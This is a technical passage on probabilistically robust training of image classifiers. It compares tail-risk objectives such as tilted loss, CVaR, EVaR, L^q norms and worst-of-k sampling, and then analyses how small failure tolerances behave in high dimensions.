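CVaR averages an image's losses above a threshold and ignores the rest. With 20 draws and a 1% tolerance, it uses one draw per image. Other objectives have no threshold and include every perturbation, giving more weight to those with higher losses.

### The tilted loss

The tilted loss exponentiates the losses, averages them and takes the logarithm of the result:

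$$T_t(L)=\frac{1}{t}\log\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}\big[e^{\,t\,L_\theta(x+\delta,y)}\big]$$

In the running example (eight losses of 0.1, one of 1.0 and one of 4.0), the average of the exponentiated losses at t = 1 is 6.62, so the tilted loss is log(6.62) = 1.89. As t approaches zero, the tilted loss approaches the mean. For small t it is roughly the mean plus t/2 times the variance, which gives 0.65 at t = 0.1. For large t it is roughly the maximum minus log(1/p)/t, where p is the share of perturbations that reach the maximum. This gives 3.54 at t = 5 and 3.77 at t = 10.

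The gradient of the tilted loss is a weighted average of the perturbations' gradients, with weights proportional to $e^{tL}$. At t = 1, the perturbation with loss 4.0 gets 83% of the weight, the one with loss 1.0 gets 4%, and the other eight share 13%. A developer can estimate the gradient without an inner loop by drawing M perturbations, computing their losses, and using the M exponentials, normalized to sum to one, as the weights.

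The estimated tilted loss is too low on average because the logarithm is concave. Suppose 1% of an image's perturbations have a loss of 10 and the rest have a loss of 0. The true tilted loss at t = 1 is 5.4, but 20 draws usually include none of the high-loss perturbations, and the average estimate is about 1.3.

Robey and colleagues argue against the tilted loss partly because its gradient becomes unstable at large t when they train deep networks. They don't explain the instability, but high curvature is one possible cause. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* that the largest curvature of the tilted loss grows in proportion to t, so the safe step size shrinks like 1/t. At t = 50, if two perturbations' losses differ by 0.1, the one with the higher loss gets about 148 times the weight of the other, and a small parameter step can change which perturbation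 dominates.

Sampling adds noise, because at large t nearly all the weight falls on the worst draw, which changes from batch to batch. The convergence bound of Li, Beirami and colleagues for stochastic training contains a factor that grows exponentially with the product of t and the range of the losses. For t = 5 and a range of 4, that factor is about 10¹⁷.

The cause may also be numerical overflow. Single-precision arithmetic cannot represent $e^{x}$ for x above about 88.7. An untrained ten-class network has a loss of about 2.3, so a naive implementation overflows on the first batch at t = 50, the largest value that Robey and colleagues tried. Subtracting the largest loss before exponentiating, and adding it back afterwards, avoids the problem. Tilting then cannot make the gradient explode, because the tilted gradient is a weighted average of the individual gradients and is never longer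 than the longest of them.

Robey and colleagues also object that t has no clear relationship to robustness, and this criticism is stronger. The weights depend on differences between losses, so the same t concentrates the weight more on some images than on others. If all ten losses in the running example were a tenth as large, the worst perturbation would get 14% of the weight at t = 1 instead of 83%, while its weight under CVaR would not change. As training lowers the losses, training with a fixed t therefore becomes more like noise training on the images that the network already handles well.

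### Tilting over images, perturbations or weights

The original method of Li, Beirami and colleagues, tilted empirical risk minimisation (TERM), does not involve perturbations. It applies the same formula to the N training examples:

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{\,t\,L_\theta(x_i,y_i)}\Big)$$

A positive t gives more weight to the examples with the highest losses, which can help a group on which the network performs poorly. A negative t gives those examples less weight, which helps when some labels are wrong.

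Tilting over images and tilting over perturbations can lead to quite different updates. Suppose one image has a loss of 3.0 with or without noise, and a second has a clean loss of 0.1 and the perturbed losses from the running example. TERM at t = 1 draws no noise and gives the first image 95% of the weight. Tilting over perturbations gives the two images equal weight and concentrates the second image's weight on its failing perturbation.

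Theory for tilting over training examples does not automatically carry over to tilting over perturbations. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk*, bound the gap between training and test performance when tilting over training examples with negative t. Negative t gives high losses less weight, which is the opposite of training on the tail.

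The distinction matters for published comparisons, which include a baseline called "TERM". Robey and colleagues list it as "tilted ERM", one of three variants of ordinary training, and cite the work on tilting over training examples. But the formula they print averages over perturbations, and their appendix states that they chose that formula's t by cross-validation. The appendix is more specific, so they most likely tilted over perturbations. *PRASS* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also reports a TERM baseline but doesn't give its formula. The baseline's accuracy under attack on MNIST is 11.26% in *PRASS* and 11.27% in Robey and colleagues' paper, which suggests shared code.

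On CIFAR-10, Robey and colleagues measured a quantile accuracy of 76.5% for the baseline at ρ = 0.01, compared with 79.2% for noise training and 88.6% for their CVaR method. The baseline also trailed noise training on MNIST and on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. This is odd for a tilt over perturbations, because the candidate values of t included 0.1, where the objective is nearly noise training, so a search that selected for quantile accuracy should have done about as well. The baseline had higher adversarial accuracy than noise training on all three datasets, so the search may have selected for something else. Either way, these results are weak evidence against tilting.

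A third option is to tilt over changes to the network's weights. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a network to keep its loss low under the worst small change to its weights, with the aim of improving performance on new data. In *Tilted Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Li, Zhou and Bilmes (2024) replace that maximum with a tilted average over random weight changes. Plain random sampling worked poorly in their tests, even with many more samples, because most random changes have small losses and carry little information. Their sampler instead adds a random change to the weights and then takes one gradient step to increase the loss. Three to five such samples per update were enough, although the procedure does not guarantee a consistent estimate of the tilted loss.

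On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 reached 71.4% accuracy with ordinary training, 76.5% with SAM and 77.8% with the tilted version. Two versions of SAM with the same computing budget as the tilted version reached 77.4% and 77.5%, so most of the gain over plain SAM came from extra computing. These are clean accuracies, and Li, Zhou and Bilmes did not test robustness to perturbed images. *Zeroth-Order Sharpness-Aware Learning with Exponential Tilting* (2025) extends tilting over weights to zeroth-order learning, which uses loss values without gradients.

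### The L^q norm

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, ran into the same sampling problem with images. Their objective is

$$\|L\|_q=\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}\big[L_\theta(x+\delta,y)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}$$

At q = 1 this is the mean loss, and as q grows it approaches the maximum. In the running example it is 1.31 at q = 2 and 3.18 at q = 10. The gradient weights are proportional to $L^{q-1}$, so at q = 2 the worst perturbation gets 69% of the total weight. These shares depend only on the ratios of the losses, so dividing every loss by ten leaves them unchanged. The effect of a fixed q therefore does not drift with the scale of the losses during training, unlike that of a fixed t.

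One can estimate the q-norm of the loss by drawing m random perturbations, averaging their losses raised to the power q, and taking the qth root, but for large q the estimate is usually too low. At q = 100, a perturbation with twice the loss of another counts about 10³⁰ times as much, so the true average depends mostly on rare, very high losses that a random sample almost never contains.

Path sampling avoids having to hit those regions by chance. Let $z(s)=\mathbb{E}[L^s]$ for s between 0 and q. Then z(0) = 1, and the logarithm of the norm is $\frac{1}{q}\log z(q)$, which is the average slope of log z(s) along the way. The slope at s equals the average of log L when perturbations come from a distribution $p_s$ that favours high losses, with density proportional to $L^s$ times that of r. This gives

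$$\log\|L\|_q=\frac{1}{q}\int_0^q \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_s}\big[\log L_\theta(x+\delta,y)\big]\,ds$$

The estimator therefore raises s from 0 to q in m equal steps, draws one perturbation from each $p_s$, and takes the geometric mean of the m losses. In the running example with q = 2, the average logarithm of the loss is −1.70 at s = 0, 0.64 at s = 1 and 1.29 at s = 2. Its average over all s from 0 to 2 is 0.27, and $e^{0.27}$ is 1.31.

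The remaining difficulty is sampling from $p_s$. Rice and colleagues use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the perturbation as a particle moving through the perturbation set. The particle starts with a random momentum, and at each step the gradient of s·log L pushes it towards higher losses. It bounces back when a pixel reaches the limit of ±ε. After a fixed number of steps, the algorithm accepts or rejects the new position by a rule that keeps $p_s$ as the long-run distribution. Each step needs a backward pass through the network, as a PGD step does.

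On an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, the two estimators agreed at q = 1. Higher q separated them:

| Estimate of the norm | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 random draws | 0.45 | 0.79 | 1.15 | 1.22 |
| Path sampling, 50 samples of 10 steps | 0.45 | 0.84 | 2.72 | 4.99 |

Rice and colleagues treat the higher estimate as the more accurate one. This is reasonable for random draws, which underestimate on average. Path sampling is not guaranteed to underestimate on average in a finite run, but the two methods agree at small q, which is reassuring. For an adversarially trained network, the estimates were close at every q because the network's loss varies little over the perturbation set.

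Even the norm with q = 1,000 is far from the worst case. On the ordinary network, PGD found an average loss of 18.1, compared with 4.99 for the norm. If a single image had these two values, its loss could be 18.1 or more on at most about 10⁻⁵⁶⁰ of the perturbation set.

Training on the norm takes a lot of compute, and Rice and colleagues report detailed training results in the main text only for MNIST. They compared 50 random draws per image with 25 path samples of two steps each. With training and evaluation both at q = 1,000, path sampling gave a loss of 0.68 and random draws gave 1.27. An adversarially trained network had a loss of 0.19 on the same measure, so adversarial training minimised the intermediate objective better than training on it directly. They found the compute required a serious obstacle on CIFAR-10, where Robey and colleagues later tried the method and reached 85.1% clean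 accuracy and 74.8% quantile accuracy at ρ = 0.01, both lower than for noise training.

### Entropic value-at-risk and PRASS

The tilted loss and the norm have no tolerance. Entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) puts one back by way of Chernoff's bound. For any t > 0, the probability that the loss is at least u is at most $\mathbb{E}[e^{tL}]/e^{tu}$. Setting this bound equal to ρ and solving for u gives a level that at most a share ρ of perturbations exceed. EVaR is the lowest such level over all t:

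$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\rho(L)=\min_{t>0}\Big\{T_t(L)+\frac{1}{t}\log\frac{1}{\rho}\Big\}$$

In the running example at ρ = 0.2, the quantile is 0.1, CVaR is 2.5 and EVaR is 3.49, with the best t at about 1.08. EVaR is always at least as large as CVaR, so it is a looser upper bound on the quantile. But it is a smooth function of the losses, and it sets t separately for each image, so t does not drift as the losses fall.

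PRASS trains on EVaR and also changes the perturbation distribution. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues start from a Gaussian and search for the Gaussian that maximises EVaR. They draw perturbations, compute the losses, weight each draw by an increasing function of $e^{tL}$, and shift the distribution's parameters towards the draws with large weights. This stochastic search needs loss values but no gradients with respect to the pixels. The network then trains on perturbations from the shifted distribution, so ρ no longer means a share of ordinary random noise.

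Their paper defines EVaR by dividing by the tolerance, as above, but its training objective divides by one minus the tolerance. At ρ = 0.01 the running example gives 4.0 with the first version and 0.76 with the second, which is close to the mean of 0.58. It is therefore unclear from the printed formulas whether the networks were trained on an extreme tail or on something close to an average.

In the PRASS paper's experiments on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, PRASS at a 1% training tolerance had 92.0% clean accuracy and 89.1% quantile accuracy at ρ = 0.05, while the CVaR method at the same tolerance had 88.5% and 78.7%. Robey and colleagues reported 93.8% and 90.6% for the CVaR method in their own paper, with the same architecture and perturbation limit. The training set-ups differ, but the advantage of PRASS may come largely from a weak baseline.

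Some of the PRASS numbers also cannot be right. On MNIST, the same network has a quantile accuracy of 98.95% at ρ = 0.05 and 98.23% at ρ = 0.1, although every image that passes at ρ = 0.05 also passes at ρ = 0.1. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the CIFAR-10 networks kept 4% to 5% accuracy. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues state that they do not aim for robustness to attackers.

They also argue that EVaR should generalise better than adversarial training, because their bound on the gap between training and test loss grows only with the logarithm of the network's width, whereas a known lower bound on the complexity of the adversarial loss grows with the square root of the input dimension. But their bound also contains a factor of at least $e^{tc}/t$, where c is the largest possible loss. With c = 10 and t = 1 this is about 22,000, and small tolerances tend to require a larger t, so the bound is of little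 use in the tail setting for which they propose the method.

### The worst of k random draws

The simplest tail method draws k random perturbations of an image and trains on the one with the highest loss. It needs k forward passes and one backward pass. Its average behaviour is easy to work out. Rank the perturbations by loss, and let u be the share with a lower loss than a given one. That perturbation is the worst of k draws only if the other k − 1 all fall below it, which has probability $u^{k-1}$, and any of the k draws could be the one in question. Writing Q(u) for the loss at rank u, the expected objective is

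$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L_1,\dots,L_k)\big]=\int_0^1 k\,u^{k-1}\,Q(u)\,du$$

Worst-of-k training therefore applies fixed weights to the loss quantiles, with weight k at the very top and almost none near the bottom. In the running example, five draws include the loss of 4.0 with probability 41%, and the expected worst loss is 1.93. With 20 draws, it is 3.62.

The gradient of the largest of k losses is an unbiased estimate of this objective's gradient, whereas a sample estimate of CVaR gives a biased gradient for CVaR. This objective also describes more accurately what the CVaR algorithm optimizes at small tolerances. With 20 draws and ρ of 0.05 or less, the empirical CVaR is the largest of the 20 losses, and its expectation is the integral above with k = 20. That objective puts 64% of its weight on the worst 5% of perturbations and 18% on the worst 1%.

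The weakness of worst-of-k sampling is that it leaves some weight outside the tail. Putting half of the weight on the worst 1% takes 69 draws per image. The objective is also a mixture of CVaRs at many tolerances, which average 2/(k+1), or 9.5% for k = 20, so k does not set a single tolerance.

### The same game with different limits

In all of these objectives, an adversary can make some perturbations more likely but cannot choose one directly. The adversary replaces r with another distribution s, and the network is trained on the average loss under s. The objectives differ in how they limit the choice of s. With no limit, the adversary would put all the probability on the worst perturbation, which is adversarial training.

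CVaR caps the density, so a perturbation can be at most 1/ρ times as likely under s as it was originally. At ρ = 0.2, the probability of each of the ten perturbations can rise from 10% to at most 50%, so the adversary splits the probability between the two worst and gets an average loss of 2.5.

For the tilted loss the adversary pays a price:

$$T_t(L)=\max_s\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim s}[L]-\frac{1}{t}\,\mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,r)\Big\}$$

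The KL divergence, the average of log(s/r) under s, measures how far s has moved from r. At t = 1 the adversary in the running example raises the average loss to 3.36, and subtracting the penalty of 1.47 leaves 1.89.

EVaR limits the KL divergence from r instead of penalizing it. Substituting the formula for the tilted loss into the definition of EVaR turns the extra term log(1/ρ)/t into this limit, so EVaR is the highest average loss over all s with KL(s‖r) ≤ log(1/ρ). Any distribution that satisfies CVaR's density cap of 1/ρ also satisfies this limit, so EVaR is never smaller than CVaR.

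In worst-of-k training, the adversary can put a weight of at most $1-(1-p)^k$ on a region of probability p. By Hölder's inequality, the L^q norm is also a maximum over weightings of the losses, but its weights need not sum to one. In the running example at q = 2 they sum to 0.44, so training with the norm takes smaller steps on images whose losses are very uneven.

| Objective | Setting | Value on the running example | Share of gradient weight on the loss of 4.0 |
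|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | none | 0.58 | 10% |
| L^q norm | q = 2 | 1.31 | 69% |
| Tilted loss | t = 1 | 1.89 | 83% |
| Worst of k | k = 5 | 1.93 | 41% |
| CVaR | ρ = 0.2 | 2.5 | 50% |
| EVaR | ρ = 0.2 | 3.49 | 86% |
| Maximum | none | 4.0 | 100% |

CVaR and worst-of-k assign weights to perturbations by the rank of their losses. If the loss of 4.0 rose to 8.0, the weights in the CVaR and worst-of-k rows would stay the same, but the tilted loss's weight on that perturbation would rise from 83% to more than 99%.

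The limits also determine how much weight a very rare failure can get. Suppose the network fails badly on a region that makes up 10⁻¹⁴ of the perturbation set. At ρ = 0.01, the CVaR adversary can raise the region's probability to at most 10⁻¹², and the adversary of worst-of-20 training can raise it to about 2 × 10⁻¹³. The EVaR adversary can raise it to about 16%, because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the increase. In theory, then, EVaR at a 1% tolerance gives substantial weight to failures that get almost none under CVaR. An estimate from 20 random draws doesn't capture this weight, since the draws essentially never land in the region.

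## What a small tolerance demands in high dimensions

A network that is right on 99% of random perturbations can still make errors very close to the clean image, at a distance that depends on the number of input dimensions. For a linear classifier, a short calculation gives this distance and also explains why tail objectives reduce accuracy so little.

### The distance for a linear classifier

A linear classifier with two classes labels an input x by the sign of w·x + b, so its decision boundary is a hyperplane. A correctly classified x lies at distance v = |w·x + b|/‖w‖₂ from the boundary, where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the weights. An attacker who moves x straight towards the boundary needs a perturbation of length v to reach it.

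Now let the perturbation set be an ℓ₂ ball, meaning all δ of Euclidean length at most ε, and draw δ uniformly from it. The label changes only if the component of δ in the direction of the plane exceeds v. In high dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume lies next to its surface, so δ almost always has length close to ε. That length is spread evenly over d directions, so the component in any one direction is nearly normal with standard deviation ε/√d. The failure probability is therefore

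$$q(x)\approx 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{v\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. Setting q(x) equal to ρ gives the smallest distance that satisfies the tolerance:

$$v_\rho\approx\frac{z_\rho\,\varepsilon}{\sqrt d},\qquad z_\rho=\Phi^{-1}(1-\rho)$$

Robey and colleagues derive the same formula in their appendix. For ρ = 0.01 the normal quantile z is 2.33, and for CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072, √d is 55.4, so the distance is 0.042ε. An input can therefore meet the 1% tolerance even when an attacker needs only 4.2% of the allowed budget to change its label.

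Lowering the tolerance helps slowly, because z grows only like the square root of log(1/ρ).

| Tolerance ρ | z | Distance, as a share of ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.28 | 2.3% |
| 0.01 | 2.33 | 4.2% |
| 0.001 | 3.09 | 5.6% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4.75 | 8.6% |
| 10⁻¹² | 7.03 | 12.7% |

Protecting against an attacker with half the budget requires the plane to be at least ε/2 away. The part of the ball beyond a plane at distance tε fits inside a smaller ball of radius ε√(1−t²), so its share of the volume is at most (1−t²)^{d/2}, which is less than e^{−dt²/2}. With t = 1/2, the looser bound is e^{−d/8}, or about 10⁻¹⁶⁷, and the tighter one is below 10⁻¹⁹¹. A developer would therefore have to set ρ below 10⁻¹⁹¹. Random draws cannot enforce a tolerance that small, since 20 draws per image are too few even for 1%.

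### The pixel box

The usual perturbation set for CIFAR-10 is a box (an ℓ∞ ball), in which each pixel value moves by at most ε. The attacker shifts the score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Each random pixel change has standard deviation ε/√3, so the random shift in the score has standard deviation ε‖w‖₂/√3. As a share of the worst-case shift, the margin that a tolerance ρ requires is

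$$\frac{z_\rho\,\|w\|_2}{\sqrt3\,\|w\|_1}$$

With equal weights, this fraction is z/√(3d), which is 2.33/96 = 2.4% at ρ = 0.01 and d = 3,072. At ε = 8/255, an attacker can overcome that margin by changing about 600 of the 3,072 pixel values by one step of 1/255. Robustness to half the budget also requires a tolerance below e^{−d/8}, and a sharper bound lowers this to about 10⁻⁵⁴⁵.

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, proved that for the box, the noise size that fools a linear classifier is of order ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ times the attack size that fools it. This ratio of norms ranges from 1, when the classifier uses a single pixel, to √d, when all the weights are equal. For weights that point in a random direction it is about 0.8√d, which makes the 1% margin 3.0% of the worst-case shift.

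A classifier that depends equally on ten pixels needs a margin of 42% of the worst-case shift to pass at ρ = 0.01, and one that depends on a single pixel needs 98%. So a 1% tolerance can be a strong requirement when few directions matter. It is a weak requirement on images because the attacker can spread a change over thousands of pixels.

The other tail objectives do not reach much further into the tail. If the loss rises in proportion to the harmful shift in the score, as cross-entropy roughly does once the network is confidently wrong, then each objective equals the loss at a shift of some number of standard deviations under random noise.

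| Objective | Standard deviations | Share of the worst case, ℓ₂ ball | Share of the worst case, box with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of 20 draws, on average | 1.87 | 3.4% | 1.9% |
| Quantile, ρ = 0.01 | 2.33 | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| CVaR, ρ = 0.01 | 2.67 | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| EVaR, ρ = 0.01 | 3.03 | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| Maximum | 55.4 or 96 | 100% | 100% |

EVaR can give large weight to very rare failures, but this helps little here because a linear loss has no rare spikes. EVaR is √(2 log(1/ρ)) standard deviations, which stays small even when ρ is tiny because of the logarithm.

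### The Gaussian theorem

The same distance, v_ρ, appears in the main theoretical argument for probabilistically robust learning. Robey and colleagues consider two classes whose inputs follow normal distributions with unit variance in every direction, centred at μ and −μ. The perturbation set is an ℓ₂ ball of radius ε < ‖μ‖. If the classes are equally common, the most accurate classifier uses the sign of x·μ, and its clean error is Φ(−‖μ‖). At tolerance ρ, an input on the correct side of the decision plane also counts as an error if it is within v_ρ of the plane, so the error becomes Φ(−(‖μ‖ − v_ρ)).

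They proved that the best linear classifier for the quantile objective is the ordinary best classifier for a problem in which the class centres are closer together by v_ρ on each side. The gap between its error at tolerance ρ and the lowest possible clean error satisfies

$$\text{gap}=\begin{cases}O(1/\sqrt d), & 0<\rho\le 1/2\\ O(1), & \rho=0\end{cases}$$

For any positive tolerance, the gap therefore vanishes as the dimension grows, but for worst-case robustness it does not. With ‖μ‖ = 2, ε = 1 and d = 3,072, the lowest clean error is 2.3%, compared with 2.5% at ρ = 0.01, 2.8% at ρ = 10⁻⁶ and 15.9% in the worst case.

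Restricting the result to linear classifiers loses little generality. If ρ is below one half, a classifier cannot satisfy the tolerance for both labels at the same input, so no classifier can have a lower error at tolerance ρ than the lowest possible clean error. The error of the best nonlinear classifier therefore lies in the same shrinking gap, between the lowest possible clean error and the error of the best linear classifier at tolerance ρ.

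At any fixed dimension, the error rises smoothly from 2.3% to 15.9% as ρ falls, reaching 6.7% when v_ρ = ε/2. The phase transition that Robey and colleagues describe at ρ = 0 appears in the high-dimensional limit, because the tolerances that produce intermediate errors shrink to zero exponentially with the dimension.

A matching result holds for linear regression. Let y be θ·x plus noise of variance 1, with ‖θ‖ = 1 and ε = 1. The true θ has a squared error of 1 on clean inputs, about 1.07 at a 1% tolerance in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, and 3.6 in the worst case. The best linear predictor for the worst case ignores x and has an error of 2.

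#### What the theorem counts as cost

The gap is the difference between an error that includes perturbations and one that doesn't, not the clean accuracy lost by training for robustness. When the two classes are equally common, the best classifier is the same plane for every ρ, including ρ = 0, so even worst-case training loses no clean accuracy in this model.

Worst-case robustness reduces clean accuracy when one class is rarer. Suppose 10% of inputs belong to the positive class, with ‖μ‖ = 2 and ε = 1 as before. The lowest possible clean error is 1.2%. The best worst-case classifier moves the plane towards the rare class and has a clean error of 1.9%. At ρ = 0.01 the plane barely moves, and the clean error is still 1.2% to one decimal place. Because the clean error is flat around its minimum, a shift of order 1/√d raises it only by order 1/d, so a positive tolerance does even better on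 clean error than the theorem states.

The theorem also keeps ε and ‖μ‖ fixed while d grows. The pixel box behaves differently because its noise has the same standard deviation in every direction, however many pixels there are. At ε = 8/255, a 1% tolerance requires a distance of about 0.042 in any dimension. The attacker's reach grows as ε√d for equal weights and is 1.74 on CIFAR-10. Whether the tolerance's effect becomes negligible then depends on how far apart the classes are.

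### Why the cost and the protection are both small

A linear classifier meets tolerance ρ within radius ε exactly when it resists every attack within radius v_ρ. At ρ = 0.01 and CIFAR-10's input dimension, v_ρ is 4.2% of ε, so the quantile objective is equivalent to adversarial training at that smaller radius. It reduces accuracy about as much as that training would, and it protects only against attacks within that radius.

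In the example that Tsipras and colleagues used to prove a conflict between accuracy and robustness, an attacker reverses many weak features by shifting each one by twice its slight lean towards the label. With 3,072 weak features and uniform noise of the same size in place of the attack, the random shift in their average exceeds 5% of the lean less than 1% of the time. A classifier can therefore use the weak features, keep its accuracy of over 99% and easily meet the 1% tolerance. This removes the conflict, but it leaves the classifier unprotected against the original attack, which still reverses every weak feature.

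A developer could keep the 1% tolerance and use larger noise instead. The required distance grows in proportion to the noise, while cutting ρ from 0.01 to 0.001 raises it by only a third. To cover an attacker with half the budget, the noise ball would have to be 12 times as large as the attack ball. For the box with equal weights the factor is 21, so the noise would range over ±165/255 and wipe out most of the image.

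Accuracy falls as networks are trained and tested on larger noise. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) trained CIFAR-10 networks on Gaussian noise and tested each on noise of the same size. With a pixel range of 1, accuracy was 94.8% at a standard deviation of 0.025, which is slightly above that of uniform noise within ±8/255. It fell to 90.4% at 0.075, 77.5% at 0.15 and 62.2% at 0.25. In the linear calculation, covering a 4/255 attack at a 1% tolerance takes a standard deviation of about 0.37. At that noise level, the accuracy advantage over adversarial training would probably be gone.

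### Do neural networks behave like planes?

Neural networks have curved decision boundaries, so none of this has to carry over to them. With a failure probability of 1%, the clean image could have almost any level of protection. The failures could all lie near the surface of the ball, which would leave the image safe from an attacker with half the budget, or they could include points right next to the image. Experiments are needed to tell which case is closer to the truth for trained networks.

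The early paper *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) separated robustness to noise from robustness to attacks for linear and quadratic classifiers. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended the theory to curved boundaries and tested it on networks. It considers an attacker restricted to perturbations in a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space. If the boundary is flat, the smallest successful perturbation in that subspace is about √(d/m) times as long as the smallest one overall. An attacker limited to a single random direction (m = 1) therefore needs a perturbation about √d times as long as an unrestricted attacker (m = d) does.

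For curved boundaries, they proved nearly the same ratio if the curvature is small enough. The limit on curvature is proportional to m/d, so the assumption is strictest for purely random noise.

To test the prediction, they searched for the smallest successful perturbation in random subspaces and divided its length by the predicted length. They averaged this ratio over 1,000 images for each network. A ratio of 1 means that the network behaves like a plane.

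| Network and dataset | m/d = 1/4 | m/d = 1/16 | m/d = 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.10 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.04 |

The agreement is very good, at least on average, but it covers only subspaces with at least 1% of the dimensions, not single random directions. Fawzi and colleagues also estimated curvature from two-dimensional slices, and for one of three classifiers the estimate met their condition at m/d = 0.001, which is still more than a hundred dimensions for ImageNet images.

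Their result also shows that an attacker needs to search only a few directions. An input that only just meets a 1% tolerance with a flat boundary lies zε/√d from that boundary, so an attacker with budget ε needs a subspace of about m = z² = 5.4 dimensions. An attacker who can freely combine six random directions succeeds about half the time, and one who can combine ten succeeds 86% of the time. The smallest subspace that Fawzi and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 has 31 dimensions. At the measured ratio of 1.10, an attacker confined to it would need less than half of ε on average.

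#### Testing the formula at a 1% failure rate

Ford and colleagues tested the relation that matters most for a tolerance. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and a flat boundary, an input with failure probability q has its nearest error at distance

$$v=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$$

With σ = 0.1 and q = 0.01, this is 0.23, which is again 4.2% of the length of a typical noise vector in 3,072 dimensions (5.54).

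For each test image, they found the σ at which 1% of noisy copies are misclassified, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. They tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks trained normally or on Gaussian noise, and one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Most images lay close to the line the formula predicts. Since PGD may miss the nearest error, the measured distances are upper bounds on the true ones.

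The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than its noise performance would suggest. Compared with adversarial training, noise training raised the σ that an image could tolerate by more and the distance to the nearest error by less. So the fixed relation between noise and attacks depends on how these networks were trained, and adversarial training can weaken it.

Individual images vary more than the medians suggest. For an ImageNet picture of a panda, the classifier labeled 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 as "miniature poodle". The formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and a search for that class found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found "indri" at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance predicted from the poodle errors.

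The clearest exception is an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially. Its accuracy under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. When random pixels were turned black or white, it scored 27.5% and the ordinary network 81.4%. The adversarially trained network has learned to round pixel values to dark or light, which removes small changes to each pixel but can let a few large ones through. Robustness to attacks within one perturbation set therefore does not guarantee robustness to noise outside it.

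#### A bound for every classifier

Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to derive a bound that holds for any decision boundary. If a share q of the noisy copies of an image are errors, with q below one half, at least half of all the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(q) of an error. A flat boundary attains this bound, so no curved boundary with the same failure probability can give a larger median distance to the nearest error.

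At q = 0.01, a typical noisy copy is therefore within 2.33σ of an error, although it is 55σ from the clean image. For a typical noisy copy to be half as far from the nearest error as it is from the clean image, q must be below about 10⁻¹⁶⁸, whatever the architecture or training method.

The bound applies to noisy copies of an image, not to the image itself, which can be closer to an error or farther from one. It still matters because deployed classifiers often receive noisy images, and an attacker may start from one. Ford and colleagues measured the distance to errors for five networks by running 200 steps of PGD from 1,000 noisy copies of each test image. The networks were already close to the bound, so there is little room to move errors farther from noisy images without also making errors under noise much rarer.

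### How many examples learning takes

A classifier that meets the tolerance on its training images may miss it on new ones, and the number of examples needed to prevent this also depends on ρ. Learning theorists usually measure the richness of a class of classifiers by its VC dimension, the largest number of points on which the class can produce every possible labeling. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension is enough for learning, and the number of examples needed to get within τ of the best error grows in proportion to the VC dimension divided by τ².

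Robey and colleagues proved that a positive tolerance can make learning much easier than worst-case robustness does. For any ρ₀ below one half they construct a class for which the number of examples needed is

$$N=\begin{cases}\Theta\big(\log_2(1/\rho_0)/\tau^2\big), & \rho=0\\ \Theta\big(1/\tau^2\big), & \rho_0\le\rho\le1-\rho_0\end{cases}$$

The construction starts with m = ⌈log₂(1/ρ₀)⌉ + 1 points whose perturbation sets do not overlap. Each m-bit string defines a classifier that outputs 0 in a tiny hole near each point i whose i-th bit is 1, and outputs 1 everywhere else. An attacker finds any hole that exists, so the losses on the m points can form all 2^m patterns, and a learner needs enough data to tell these patterns apart. At tolerance ρ₀ or above, the holes are too small to affect the loss.

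For ρ₀ = 0.01 the construction uses eight points, so the advantage is modest. A smaller ρ₀ makes the class harder to learn in the worst case but no harder at a 1% tolerance, so the advantage has no upper limit.

However, we can conclude little about neural networks from this result. Once the tolerance excludes the holes, every classifier in the class has the same loss on every input, so the learner needs data only to estimate their common loss. The theorem also guarantees only that some such class exists. As in the linear calculation, the tolerance makes the problem easier by ignoring the failures that an attacker would exploit.

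#### When proper learning fails

Other classes can remain hard even with a tolerance if learning must be proper, meaning that the learner must return a classifier from the class it started with. Training a network of fixed architecture is proper learning in this sense. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed in 2019 that proper learning can fail for worst-case robustness even when the VC dimension is finite. Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, showed that for every tolerance ρ from 0 up to 1 there is a class with VC dimension at most 1 for which proper learning fails under the quantile objective. Their proof uses standard ℓ_p balls with uniform noise, so the failure does not require an unusual perturbation distribution.

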